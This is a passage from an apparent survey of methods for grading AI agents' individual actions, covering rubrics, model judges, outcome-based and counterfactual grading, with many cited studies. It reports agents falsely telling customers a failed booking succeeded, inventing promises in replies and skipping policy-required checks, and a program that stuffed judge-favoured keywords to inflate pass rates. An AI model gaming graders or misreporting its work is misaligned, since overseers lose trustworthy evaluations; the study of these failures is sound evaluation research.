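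The logic flag was the most common for GPT-4o in this part of the benchmark, at 31.3% of cases. The flag rates don't show how many of the flagged steps a competent person would have defended.

### Criteria written for a particular step

A general rubric may be too vague to distinguish a good search from a bad one, so *ARCO* uses criteria written for each step. Its agent answers questions by searching for passages. At each step, a trained model is given the question, the prefix and the action, and writes three criteria. It scores the action from −1 to 1 on each, and the average is the score for the step.

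Because this score is an average, high scores on some criteria can hide a failure on another. If a search puts the agent over its search limit, the criterion for that limit may get −1, but scores of 1 on the other two criteria would still bring the average to 0.33. Writing more criteria doesn't necessarily make the assessment broader. In one experiment, the model wrote nine criteria per step, but they covered only about three distinct themes. A theme that appears in four of the nine criteria gets four times the weight of a theme that appears once.

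The specific criteria helped in training. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two sources, an agent built on Qwen3-4B answered 42.8% correctly after training with the specific criteria and 38.0% after training with three fixed criteria. With Llama-3.2-3B, the difference was smaller, 36.4% against 35.0%. These figures measure how useful the scores were for training, not how often they were right about a step.

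To test whether a rubric is specific to its action, the researchers showed GPT-4o-mini the rubric and four actions from the same run, without the question or the prefix, and asked which action the rubric was written for. It chose correctly 42% to 55% of the time, depending on the dataset and the model, compared with 25% by chance. So the criteria contain information about the particular step, but often not enough to identify it.

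In one failure, the agent had found the astronaut Bertalan Farkas's birth date and needed that of another astronaut, Hans Schlegel. The rubric specified "the missing person's birth date", and GPT-4o-mini incorrectly picked a search for Farkas instead of one for Schlegel. *ARCO* proposes that criteria for searches should name the person or fact in question.

A higher score on the test does not necessarily mean a better rubric. The model writes the criteria after seeing the action, so the easiest way to get 100% would be to copy the action into the criteria. Such a rubric would be perfectly specific to the action, but it would approve whatever the agent had done because it would contain no standard for judging it.

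### When a rubric becomes a hidden reference

Copying a rubric from one action causes the opposite error, in which a grader rejects other acceptable actions. Suppose somebody turns the refusal in the airline case into three criteria: the agent declines the cancellation, cites the 24-hour rule and mentions insurance. An agent that offers to move the customer to another flight would fail all three, because the rubric accepts only rewordings of the refusal. The rubric's author can detect this problem by applying it to several different actions that experts already consider acceptable, such as the look-up, the question and the offer of another flight. If only the original refusal passes, the grader is still comparing every action with a single reference.

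Wahi describes a correct agent that failed for this reason. A human reviewer and the agent both flagged a revenue target in a services agreement as invalid. The agent said the contractor did not control whether the target would be met, while the reviewer said such a clause belonged in another type of contract. A model judge compared the two explanations and failed the agent because its answer lacked a standard phrase.

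Judges that rely on expected wording also produce false accepts. In another of Wahi's experiments, a program rewrote an agent's instructions to raise its score. The program detected that the judge favoured certain keywords and added an instruction to begin every explanation with a preamble full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at identifying defects.

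### Searching for a better rubric

A developer can test different rubrics on many labelled examples instead of deriving criteria from one good action. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* introduces RubricForge, which automates this. RubricForge grades whole runs, but a developer could apply the same procedure to labelled steps.

RubricForge starts with a generic rubric. A judge model uses it to grade a small batch of runs whose true outcomes are known. A language model then uses the runs the judge got wrong, along with their correct labels, to rewrite the rubric so that it describes visible signs of success or failure. RubricForge keeps a new version only if it does at least as well as the best previous one on a separate set of runs. The judge model doesn't change, and an unreadable reply from it counts as a fail.

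In the experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was both the agent and the judge. On τ-bench, the search used 85 runs for finding mistakes and 26 for choosing between rubrics. Agreement on those 26 rose from 17 to 20. The winning rubric had five criteria:

1. The agent identifies the customer successfully.
2. It finds and verifies the order.
3. It carries out the request under the policy, with the customer's explicit confirmation.
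4. It calls tools without errors.
5. It communicates clearly.

The final test had 62 new runs, of which 52 were failures. The generic rubric passed 9 of the failures, and the new one passed 6. That is a third fewer, though the paper describes it as about half as many. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, wrongly passed runs fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47.

The three additional failures the new rubric caught all came from the airline domain. In one, the booking tool returned an error because the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The judge was right to fail this run, but the main criterion it cited was identifying the customer, which has little to do with a payment error. Removing that criterion left the number of false accepts unchanged. Removing the one about carrying out the request raised the number from 6 to 7, and removing the one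 about tool errors lowered it to 5. The criterion a judge cites may therefore not be the reason for its verdict.

These results are weak evidence that the search produced a better grader. The difference in agreement between the two rubrics wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.248), and the judge failed 8 of the 10 successful runs with either rubric. With the new rubric, its scores had an AUROC of 0.485, so they separated successes from failures no better than chance. The new rubric mainly made a poor judge stricter, and the stricter judge happened to fail no more of the successful runs than before.

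Rewriting a rubric can also fail to improve a judge's scores. Wahi reports four successive revisions to the rubric of a judge that rated code quality on a five-point scale. The revisions included tighter definitions and score caps for known defects, but exact agreement with the reference ratings fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. A fifth revision kept the same criteria but made the judge write its reasons before its score, and agreement rose to 51.9%. Experts had rated only 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model tuned to match them had rated the rest, so these percentages mostly measure agreement with another model.

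### One rubric, five judges

Even a fixed rubric doesn't fix the standard, because judges interpret it differently. Laskar and colleagues had five models grade the same customer-support conversations with the same instructions. Gemma-4-31B gave the highest average score on every one of the five numerical dimensions:

| Dimension (1 to 5) | Gemma-4-31B | Range of the other four judges |
|---|---|---|
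| Following the workflow | 3.03 | 2.33–2.72 |
| Correct tool use | 3.29 | 2.65–2.89 |
| Complying with the rules | 4.58 | 3.71–4.37 |
| Communication | 3.51 | 2.74–3.33 |
| Efficiency | 3.04 | 2.21–2.77 |

The required minimum of 4 turned small differences in scores into large differences in verdicts. Gemma-4-31B gave GPT-5.4, the best agent in the study, an average score of 4.03 for following the workflow and passed 58.6% of the agent's conversations. GPT-5.5 gave the same agent an average of 3.25 and passed 33.8%. Across all pairs of judges, the verdicts agreed 84.2% of the time, but many of these agreements were on conversations that nearly every judge failed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

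The judges agreed more closely on which agents were best. All five ranked GPT-5.4 first, GPT-5.4-mini second and Gemini-2.5-Flash third, so a team that only wants the best agent would choose GPT-5.4 with any of these judges. But if the team requires a pass rate of at least 50% before deployment, GPT-5.4 qualifies under Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B and fails under the other three. The study has no human verdicts on these conversations, so it can't show whether Gemma-4-31B was too lenient or the others were too strict.

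## Judging the action by how things turned out

Outcome-based grading judges an agent's actions by how the run ended, for example by running a program's tests or comparing the final database with a stored correct one. This is useful because graders who disagree about how well an agent followed its workflow may still agree on whether it cancelled the right booking.

The simplest method is to pass every action in a successful run and fail every action in a failed run. The grader only needs to know what a correct ending looks like, so nobody has to list acceptable actions or write criteria for them.

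Judging an action by its run's outcome is unreliable because a run has many actions but only one outcome. Suppose each action is acceptable with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a run of *n* actions succeeds only if all of them are acceptable. An acceptable action is then rejected whenever at least one of the other *n* − 1 actions is bad, so the false-reject rate is 1 − *p*ⁿ⁻¹. With *p* = 0.95, that is 43% for a 12-step run and 77% for a 30-step run. No bad action passes in this model, but real agents sometimes recover from a mistake or make a harmless one, so in practice some bad actions pass too.

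### Three steps in ten

The step labels that Fan and colleagues collected make it possible to estimate both errors on real runs. For τ²-bench they published these figures:

| | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 126 | 124 |
| Average steps per run | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| Correct steps | 89.3% | 47.3% |
| Neutral steps | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| Incorrect steps | 8.0% | 48.0% |

The successful runs contain about 126 × 12.6 = 1,588 steps, of which 8.0%, or 127, are incorrect. The failed runs contain about 124 × 15.8 = 1,959 steps, of which 47.3%, or 927, are correct. Labelling every step correct if its run succeeded and incorrect if its run failed therefore mislabels about 1,054 of 3,547 steps, or 29.7%. If neutral steps count as acceptable, the 92 neutral steps in failed runs are also mislabelled, which raises the share to 32.3%.

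Most of these errors are false rejects. With neutral steps counted as acceptable, the false-reject rate is about 41% and the false-accept rate about 12%, so this method errs in the opposite direction from most model judges. It is also no more accurate overall than passing every step, which would mislabel the 30.1% of steps that are incorrect. A step from a failed run is six times as likely to be incorrect as one from a successful run. But about half the steps in failed runs are acceptable, so a grader who knows only that a run failed has about an even chance of judging any one of its steps correctly.

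The estimate is approximate because it multiplies rounded averages. Across the whole dataset, the same multiplication gives about 8,670 steps, slightly more than the 8,509 that people labelled. The estimate also assumes that the published shares are averages over steps, not runs.

A bigger issue is that the dataset's rules also count a step as incorrect if it depends on an earlier mistake, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated subtask. Some of these steps would be sensible if judged on their own. If a quarter of the steps labeled incorrect would be correct on their own, judging by outcome would mislabel 35.4% of steps instead of 29.7%.

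The result also varies by task type. The same calculation, excluding neutral steps, gives about 20% for HotpotQA, 24% for GAIA (research questions that need web searches) and 37% for BFCL (tasks that require a series of tool calls). In failed BFCL runs, 64.3% of the steps were correct.

Part of the reason is when the first mistake happens. Fan and colleagues found that on τ²-bench it tends to come late, after the agent has done a lot of useful work. Coding agents can go wrong much earlier. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) puts the decisive step a median of 28% of the way through the run, usually at a read action, although model judges disproportionately blamed edits.

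### Broken rules behind a correct result

A customer asks an airline's agent to cancel her ticket and says she booked it this morning. The agent cancels it without looking up the booking date. She was telling the truth, so the policy allowed the cancellation and the final database is correct. If she had lied about the date, the same action would have violated the policy.

In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) call it a near-miss when an agent skips a check that the policy requires but the result is correct anyway. To find such cases, they used software that turns each rule of the airline policy into a short program. The program for the 24-hour rule, for instance, looks up the booking and compares its date with the current time. For every write action in a run, their detector runs the relevant programs, records which information they look up, and searches the earlier part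 of the run for a tool call that gave the agent the same information. Any equivalent call counts, so an agent that listed all the customer's reservations doesn't also have to open the one it changes.

Six models each attempted 50 airline tasks from a corrected version of τ²-bench, four times per task. Depending on the model, 8% to 17% of runs with at least one write action reached the correct final state but contained a near-miss. GPT-5-chat had the highest rate, with 17 of 98 such runs. Models that openly broke the policy more often did not have clearly more near-misses, so a low rate of visible violations does not show that an agent checks before it acts.

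These are percentages of runs. *PolicyGuide* applies the same idea to individual write actions, counting only those in successful runs. Its ordinary agent skipped a required look-up before 47.6% of these actions in the retail domain, compared with the 25.4% given earlier for the airline domain.

The detector depends heavily on the code that searches the run. Rabinovich and colleagues tested two versions against about 400 runs that one of them had labelled by hand. The version written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched every label. The version written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every near-miss, but more than half of the runs it flagged were false alarms, because it missed look-ups the agent had made. They used the Claude version for their main results. Agents most often skipped checking a flight's status before moving a customer onto it, a look-up that relies on a tool the researchers had added to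 the benchmark.

Whether a bad action leads to a bad result can also depend on the tool's design. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) contrasts an airline cancellation tool that checks only whether the reservation exists with a retail one that also checks whether the order is still pending. The airline tool lets a forbidden cancellation through, while the retail tool returns an error and changes nothing. A grader that compares final databases would fail the airline agent and could pass the retail agent, although both attempted something the policy forbids.

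Broader definitions of a violation give much higher rates. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined runs of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 that τ-bench had scored as successes. Depending on the model and domain, 27% to 78% of these runs contained at least one violation. They counted false statements about the policy, invented details such as prices, and unanswered customer questions, none of which would show up in the database. But Rabinovich and colleagues used a fixed program, while here GPT-5 judged the runs, so the rates also depend on how strictly it read the transcripts.

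### A judge that sees only the final reply

A model judge that reads only the customer's request and the agent's final reply has less information than a database check. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured what such a judge misses by planting mistakes in correct runs at a simulated support desk that handles refunds. A scripted agent follows the procedure perfectly, then a program changes one step and replays the run, so the exact location of every fault is known. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 with one fault each, 50 for each of six fault types.

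Four of the six fault types leave the final reply unchanged. In one of these, the agent issues a refund without first checking whether the customer is eligible. When Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, saw only the request and the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of these four types. These rates don't show that it detected the faults, because its input was identical for the clean run, which it flagged just as often.

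Mohammadi therefore reports paired discrimination, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their clean originals that it flags. The reply-only judge scored zero on all four fault types. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs, for a paired discrimination of 1.

The two judges differed in their instructions as well as in what they saw, so Mohammadi ran a second experiment with all four combinations. These are the results for faults that leave the reply unchanged:

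| What the judge sees | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply only | 0 | about 0 |
| All steps | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The judge had to see the agent's steps to catch these errors, and it caught more of them when instructed to check those steps. Without that instruction, it still caught every refund that skipped the eligibility check or paid the wrong amount, but only 6 of 50 cases in which the agent used the wrong tool.

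Seeing the steps did little to help the judge check the reply. In one type of fault, the agent follows the procedure correctly but adds an invented promise to its final message, such as a claim that it has also cancelled a subscription. The step-checking judge scored only 0.18 on these faults, close to the reply-only judge's 0.16. Of the four invented sentences in the test, the step-checking judge flagged the one about a voucher in all 8 runs and the other three in only 1 of 42 runs combined.

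Planted faults may also differ from the ones agents make. Mohammadi had Qwen2.5-14B run the support desk itself for 60 runs. Automatic checks found 13 faulty runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of these 13 and the step-checking judge only 6. But the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the other 47 runs, compared with 4 for the step-checking judge. The automatic checks can't detect two of the six fault types, so some of those 47 may have been faulty too. The reply-only judge was useful on this small sample because a reader could notice the agent's usual mistake in the reply.

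### What knowing the result does to a grader

So far, the grader has used the outcome as evidence. The outcome can also influence a grader who is trying to judge the action on its merits.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to perform a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although both versions gave the same facts and odds. Across all seven pairs of cases, a good outcome raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. The students Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes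 should not affect such ratings.

Each student saw both versions, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 online participants, did not show each participant both versions and found the bias again.

Experts also judge actions by their outcomes. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. Each case had a second version that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of "appropriate" ratings for the care fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was made permanent, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was made temporary. The severity of the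 injury had a significant effect in 15 of the 21 pairs.

The bias may be strongest where the right decision is unclear. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 supervisors of trainee doctors scored decisions about patients with ambiguous symptoms. They gave an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the last sentence of the case reported a good outcome and 5.25 when it reported a bad one. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care* reports a test of four cases on 191 clinicians. A bad outcome lowered their ratings in three cases, but not in the one where the care was excellent. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that outcomes affect ratings least when the grader has a clear standard. Graders have no such standard for many agent actions, because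 the actions neither match a reference nor break a rule.

Outcome bias is different from hindsight bias, which Fischhoff demonstrated in the 1970s in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. People who know that an event happened judge it to have been more likely than people who don't know, and they are largely unaware that knowing has changed their judgment. A grader with hindsight bias believes that the agent should have seen the problem coming. Baron and Hershey ruled out hindsight bias as far as possible by stating the odds, and the outcome still changed the ratings. In ordinary reviews, both biases can affect the same grade.

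They also describe two cases in which a grader can reasonably use the outcome. If the decision maker knew things that the grader doesn't, a bad result is some evidence that the decision was bad. A grader can also learn the actual odds from the outcomes of a series of similar decisions. The first justification is usually weak for AI agents, because a complete log contains the instructions, messages and tool results that the agent had when it acted.

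Much less is known about outcome bias in model judges, though comments about a run can sway them. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with access to the environment confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database correctly and gave the run 0.99. When its input included a false note from a supposed expert, the judge confirmed the same 200 rows but gave the run 0.70 and failed it. This is only indirect evidence of outcome bias in models, because the note was an opinion about the run rather than a fact about how it ended.

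### The prefix or the whole run

The obvious remedy is to hide the outcome from the grader. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, recommends this for reviews of diagnostic mistakes. For an agent, it means grading from the prefix (the record up to the action), often without the action's own result, so that the grader can't blame the agent for bad luck. A prefix grader can also run before the action takes effect, so it can stop a forbidden cancellation instead of reporting it afterwards.

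The main objection is that later events can expose a fault that was already there. Suppose the agent tells the airline customer that her fare includes free changes, and a look-up three steps later shows that it doesn't. The agent had no basis for the claim at the time, but a grader reading only the prefix might assume that it did. Similarly, a redundant look-up is easier to recognize once it returns only information that the agent already had from another tool. Fan and colleagues note that the value of a neutral step often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent uses or ignores what it found.

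A search whose results the agent never uses may have been a mistake, or it may have been sensible to try. A grader who sees the whole run has to separate faults that the later steps reveal from facts that nobody could have known at the time.

In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), Jev, the commercial model that picks from fixed options, scored every action in a set of runs, first from the prefix and then with more of the run visible. With the full run visible, an action's rank within its run moved by an average of 3.30 positions. In one household task, the agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. From the prefix, Jev gave 0.79 to putting the mug away too early, 0.23 to going to the microwave and 0.20 to opening it. The scores of the two microwave steps rose as more of the run became visible.

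In this case the later steps helped the judge, but they contained no information that the agent lacked, since the task already required heating the mug. A better judge could have given the right scores from the prefix. The average shift of 3.30 positions doesn't show which of the two rankings is more accurate, because a biased judge would also change its rankings after seeing the ending.

A compromise is to label actions using the whole run, then train a judge that sees nothing that happened after the action. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, had a strong model read complete successful runs and label each action as critical, exploratory or noisy (unproductive). The model also wrote a justification for each label, and they filtered out justifications that relied on information from after the action. The trained judge predicted the labels from the prefix, the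 agent's reasoning and the proposed action.

On 3,000 held-out decisions, the trained judge scored 70.5% on macro-F1, a measure that gives the three labels equal weight, compared with 59.9% for the best general-purpose model. The held-out labels came from the same kind of annotation as the training data, so the comparison favours the trained judge. Agents also did better when the judge's model rewrote the actions it classified as noisy, which is more independent evidence that the method works. Their average scores on six benchmarks were 3.2 to 6.7 points above those of the best alternative method.

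Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DENSE*, compared the two kinds of grading by how useful they are. Gemini 3 Flash Preview assessed each action in an agent's first attempt at a set of command-line tasks, either from the prefix or with the whole run in view. Neither version revealed whether the attempt had officially succeeded. The agent then tried the same task again with the feedback:

| Agent | First attempt | After prefix feedback | After full-run feedback |
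|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 44.6% | 42.7% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.4% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.3% | 46.8% | 47.9% |

Neither kind of feedback was consistently better, and the largest difference between them was about three points. This doesn't show which one grades actions more accurately, because an agent can benefit from a remark about what happened later even if the remark judges the action unfairly.

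### An effect that came from missing tool calls

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, tested whether later context helps a judge find real errors or just makes it more critical of everything. From each of 30 runs in the dataset of Fan and colleagues, they picked a step where an error began and an earlier, correct step. They showed the judge each step once with only the run up to that point and once with the full run. For each version, the judge gave two answers, choosing from "error", "not an error" and "can't decide". A step counted as flagged only if both answers were "error".

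Their main measure is a contrast, the number of flags that later context adds on error steps minus the number it adds on correct steps. A large positive contrast means later context exposes errors selectively. For Claude Opus 5, flags rose from 2 to 17 on error steps and from 0 to 2 on correct ones, a contrast of 15 − 2 = 13.

That would be strong support for grading with the full run, but the judge's input was faulty. Agents often leave the text of a message empty and put the action in a separate field for tool calls. The program that prepared the judge's input copied only the text, so it left out every tool call, and 53 of the 60 steps to be judged appeared blank. In the prefix version, Claude Opus 5 answered at least once for each blank step that it couldn't decide, so none counted as flagged. With the full run, it could often infer that something had gone wrong, which produced the flags.

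Xia and colleagues then restored the calls and repeated the test. Claude Opus 5 now flagged 20 of the 30 error steps from the prefix alone and 22 with the full run. It flagged 2 of the correct steps either way, so the contrast fell to 2. The reduction of 11 is equal to 0.37 per run, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.53. They also tested four other judges:

| Judge | Error steps flagged, prefix → full run | Correct steps flagged, prefix → full run | Contrast with calls restored | Contrast with calls missing |
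|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20 → 22 | 2 → 2 | 2 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 19 → 18 | 9 → 3 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20 → 21 | 7 → 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21 → 15 | 9 → 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19 → 16 | 7 → 4 | 0 | −1 |

With the calls restored, showing judges the full run helped mostly by reducing flags on correct steps. GPT-5.6-terra flagged 9 correct steps when it saw only the prefix and 3 when it saw the full run, while its flags on error steps hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 5 dropped as many flags on error steps as on correct ones, so later context only made it more lenient.

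The results don't rule out a selective benefit. For Claude Opus 5, the 95% interval for the restored contrast runs from −0.05 to 0.21 per run, so it is compatible with both no effect and about six extra flags in 30 runs. The labels are also somewhat biased toward the full run, because the people who assigned them had seen how each run continued. The 30 runs came from only 22 different user requests, in a single pipeline that Xia and colleagues chose because they had already found the fault in it.

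There was little sign in the judges' answers that the calls were missing. Claude Opus 5 often declined to decide, but GPT-5.6-terra flagged 20 of the 26 blank error steps and 13 of the 27 blank correct ones, although it couldn't see what the agent had done in any of them. The pipeline's checks also missed the problem. The files matched their recorded hashes (digital fingerprints), but a match only shows that a file hasn't changed since its hash was recorded, and these files had been incomplete from the start.

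Xia and colleagues also planted faults in the pipeline to see what else could go wrong. Two separately written checking programs accepted a tool result that did not belong to any call. In other tests, a stand-in for the judge read a file from a failed build and a file that had changed after its last check. The researchers added controls that stop the pipeline after any failed check, verify files again just before use, and match every result to a call. These controls stopped 18 of 19 planted faults before the stand-in read anything, and the remaining fault was a leftover script that never ran.

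Xia and colleagues recommend four tests for anyone who uses a model judge in this way. The first, which would have caught the original fault, is to prepare a message with no text and a single tool call, then check that the call's name and arguments appear in the judge's input. The second is to break each requirement on purpose and see whether the checks detect it. The third is to make a check fail and confirm that nothing reaches the judge, and the fourth is to alter a file after its check and confirm that the judge never receives it. They also advise reporting "cannot decide" separately from "no error", because counting the two together made the missing calls look like a benefit of hindsight.

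## Comparing the action with what else could have been done

The end of a run shows what followed from the agent's action, but not what would have followed from a different one. Counterfactual grading estimates this by comparing the action with others the agent could have taken in the same state.

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent for a flight "next Friday", which could mean this week's Friday or the one after. The agent books the later date without asking. That date may be right, but asking would have taken almost no effort.

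### Value, regret and tolerance

The value of an action is the probability that the run succeeds if the agent takes that action and then carries on as usual. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, a study of coding agents, write it as *Q(s, a)* for action *a* in state *s*. The value of the state, *V(s)*, is the average value of the actions the agent might take there, weighted by how likely it is to take each one. The regret of an action is the gap between its value and that of the best action available:

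regret(*s*, *a*) = max *Q(s, a′)* − *Q(s, a)*, where *a′* ranges over all the actions possible in *s*

The values below are invented for the Friday example. Each is an average over customers who mean the earlier date and those who mean the later one.

| Action | Value | How often the agent does this | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask which Friday she means | 95% | 10% | 0 |
| Book the later Friday | 60% | 70% | 35 points |
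| Book the earlier Friday | 35% | 20% | 60 points |
| End the conversation | 0% | never | 95 points |

The value of this state is 0.1 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% + 0.2 × 35%, or 58.5%.

The grader accepts an action if its regret is no larger than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 10 points, asking passes and both bookings fail. Because the grader compares only the action's value with the best value available, it doesn't need a list of acceptable actions. An action that nobody foresaw, such as holding a seat on both dates, passes if its value is at least 85%. If two actions tie for the best value, both pass.

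### Chess, where an engine supplies the values

Chess players have used this kind of grading for years. Lichess, a chess website, analyses games with Stockfish, an engine that scores each position in centipawns, where 100 centipawns is roughly the value of a pawn. The site converts a score of *c* centipawns into a chance of winning:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208*c*)) − 1)

A move's regret is how much it lowers Win%, the player's chance of winning. No move can raise Win%, because a position's value is already calculated assuming the player will make the best move. Losing 300 centipawns from an even position lowers Win% from 50% to about 25%, but the same loss from a lead of 1,000 centipawns lowers it only from about 97.5% to 93%.

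*Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), a study of chess commentary by language models, gives the thresholds Lichess uses to grade moves. A move that loses up to 10 points is good, 10 to 20 is an inaccuracy, 20 to 30 is a mistake, and more than 30 is a blunder. The study excluded 60 of its 325 positions because the move was an inaccuracy, and human annotators often disagree with the engine about such moves for sound practical reasons.

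The tolerance applies to each move separately, so small losses can add up. A player who loses 9 points on each of five moves loses 45 in total, yet every move counts as good. As Lichess points out, the engine also doesn't measure how hard a move was to find. A move can therefore have high regret only because no human would have seen the best alternative. That makes regret a stricter standard than membership of *A(s)*, which requires only that a competent person could defend the action.

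### Estimating the values by trial

No such engine exists for customer service or software repair, so the grader has to estimate the values by experiment:

1. Restore the state as it was just before the action.
2. Propose some alternative actions.
3. Take each action from the restored state and let an agent finish the run, *n* times per action.
4. Compare the average results.

If each continuation scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, an action's estimated value *p* is the share of its *n* continuations that succeed. The standard error of *p*, the typical size of its sampling error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The standard error of the difference between two actions with estimated values *p₁* and *p₂*, each based on *n* continuations, is √((*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*))/*n*).

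An early use of this method with language models was in mathematics, where restoring a state only requires keeping the first lines of a solution. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) had a model finish each partial solution eight times and compared the final answers with the known one. A step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, while its hard label, which was used for training, is a pass if at least one continuation does. The hard label is lenient, since a step that leaves only a 10% chance of success passes 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). VinePPO, a training method from 2024, estimated the value of each partial solution from repeated continuations instead of using a trained model to predict it.

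*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the number of continuations needed by using binary search to find the first mistake in a solution. The method generates several continuations from the middle of the solution, and if they all fail, the first mistake is probably in the first half. Repeatedly halving the solution this way finds the mistake among 16 steps in about four rounds. The search works less well for agents because they sometimes recover from a mistake.

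Eight continuations are far too few to grade a single action. If one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 60%, the standard error of the difference is 25 points, two and a half times the difference itself. The number of continuations needed per action is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)) / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good actions will appear to differ in 5% of tests. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%.

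| Success rates of the two actions | Continuations per action |
|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 36 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | about 1,560 |

Reliably applying a tolerance of 10 points, as in chess, therefore takes several hundred continuations per action. *ProAct* (2026), on agents that plan ahead in games, reports that even a small 4-billion-parameter model needs 3 to 6 seconds per step. At that speed, 385 continuations of ten steps each, run one after another, would take about 3 to 6.5 hours. *ProAct* instead finishes the runs with random moves. This is fast, but it measures the value of a state to a player who moves at random.

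Comparing an action with the highest-scoring of several alternatives tends to overestimate its regret. Suppose the action and five alternatives all have a true success rate of 50%, and the grader continues each alternative eight times. The highest-scoring alternative will appear to succeed about 70% of the time on average, so the action will seem to have a regret of about 20 points even though no alternative is better. The grader can avoid this bias by choosing the best alternative with one set of continuations and estimating its value with a fresh set.

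### Replay studies on agents

Recent studies of agents run far fewer continuations than this because they use the results for training. Li and colleagues pick up to four steps in a coding agent's run where the agent was uncertain, preferring edits and shell commands. At each step they restore the repository, sample one different action from the same agent and let the agent finish the task once. The original action's score is the difference between the two results, so it can only be 1, 0 or −1.

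In one run, the agent read a test file at its third step and went on to fix the bug. In the alternative run, it read the documentation instead and failed, so reading the test file scored 1. Li and colleagues warn that a single pair of runs doesn't establish that the action caused the difference in outcome. If both actions had a 50% chance of success, the two results would differ half the time by luck.

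Such noisy scores can still be useful in training, where the errors average out over thousands of runs. After equal training time on the same hardware, the agent trained with replays solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, compared with 36.7% for one trained only on final results. When the number of original runs was held equal, replaying raised the computing time from 188 to 321 GPU-hours. In a smaller test, the advantage disappeared when Li and colleagues quadrupled the overhead of saving, restoring and replaying.

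*TSR* (2026) gives further evidence that continuations provide information about individual actions. It continues several candidate actions to the end of the task and keeps the most promising partial runs. In two tests, this raised success by 8.1 and 9.6 points over generating several complete runs and keeping the best, though it needed extra computation.

Another way to save money is to replay only some actions. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, study agents that answer questions by searching for passages and checking claims against them. A model first predicts how much better each action is than an alternative; call this prediction *d*. The method then replays the action with probability *q* and observes the actual difference *D* between the two results. The estimate is

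- *d* + (*D* − *d*)/*q* if the method replayed the action
- *d* if it did not

Suppose the predicted difference is 0.2, the probability of replaying the action is 0.1, and a replay would show a difference of 1. The estimate is 0.2 + 0.8/0.1 = 8.2 if the method replays the action and 0.2 if it doesn't. Averaged over the random choice of whether to replay, the estimate is 1, which is correct. But neither 8.2 nor 0.2 is a sensible grade for this action, because the true difference is 1 and can't be higher. The method is therefore better for answering questions about averages, such as whether an agent's searches tend to help, than for grading a single search.

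Meng and colleagues' method also depends on a verifier that reliably checks the final result. Their agent gave a correct answer with complete evidence on 36.8% of questions in MuSiQue, a test that requires linking several facts. When they corrupted 20% of the verifier's labels, the figure fell to 30.2%. More replays wouldn't fix this, because the same faulty verifier checks every continuation.

### States that nobody can restore

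An exact copy of a state includes more than files. Meng and colleagues' snapshots also contain the search index, the tools' internal counters and the state of the random number generators. Li and colleagues ran the known solution of each coding task three times and discarded any task whose test results differed between runs. This removed 6.8% of the tasks in one collection and 9.4% in another. They also froze the versions of all software packages so that an installation command would have the same effect in every continuation.

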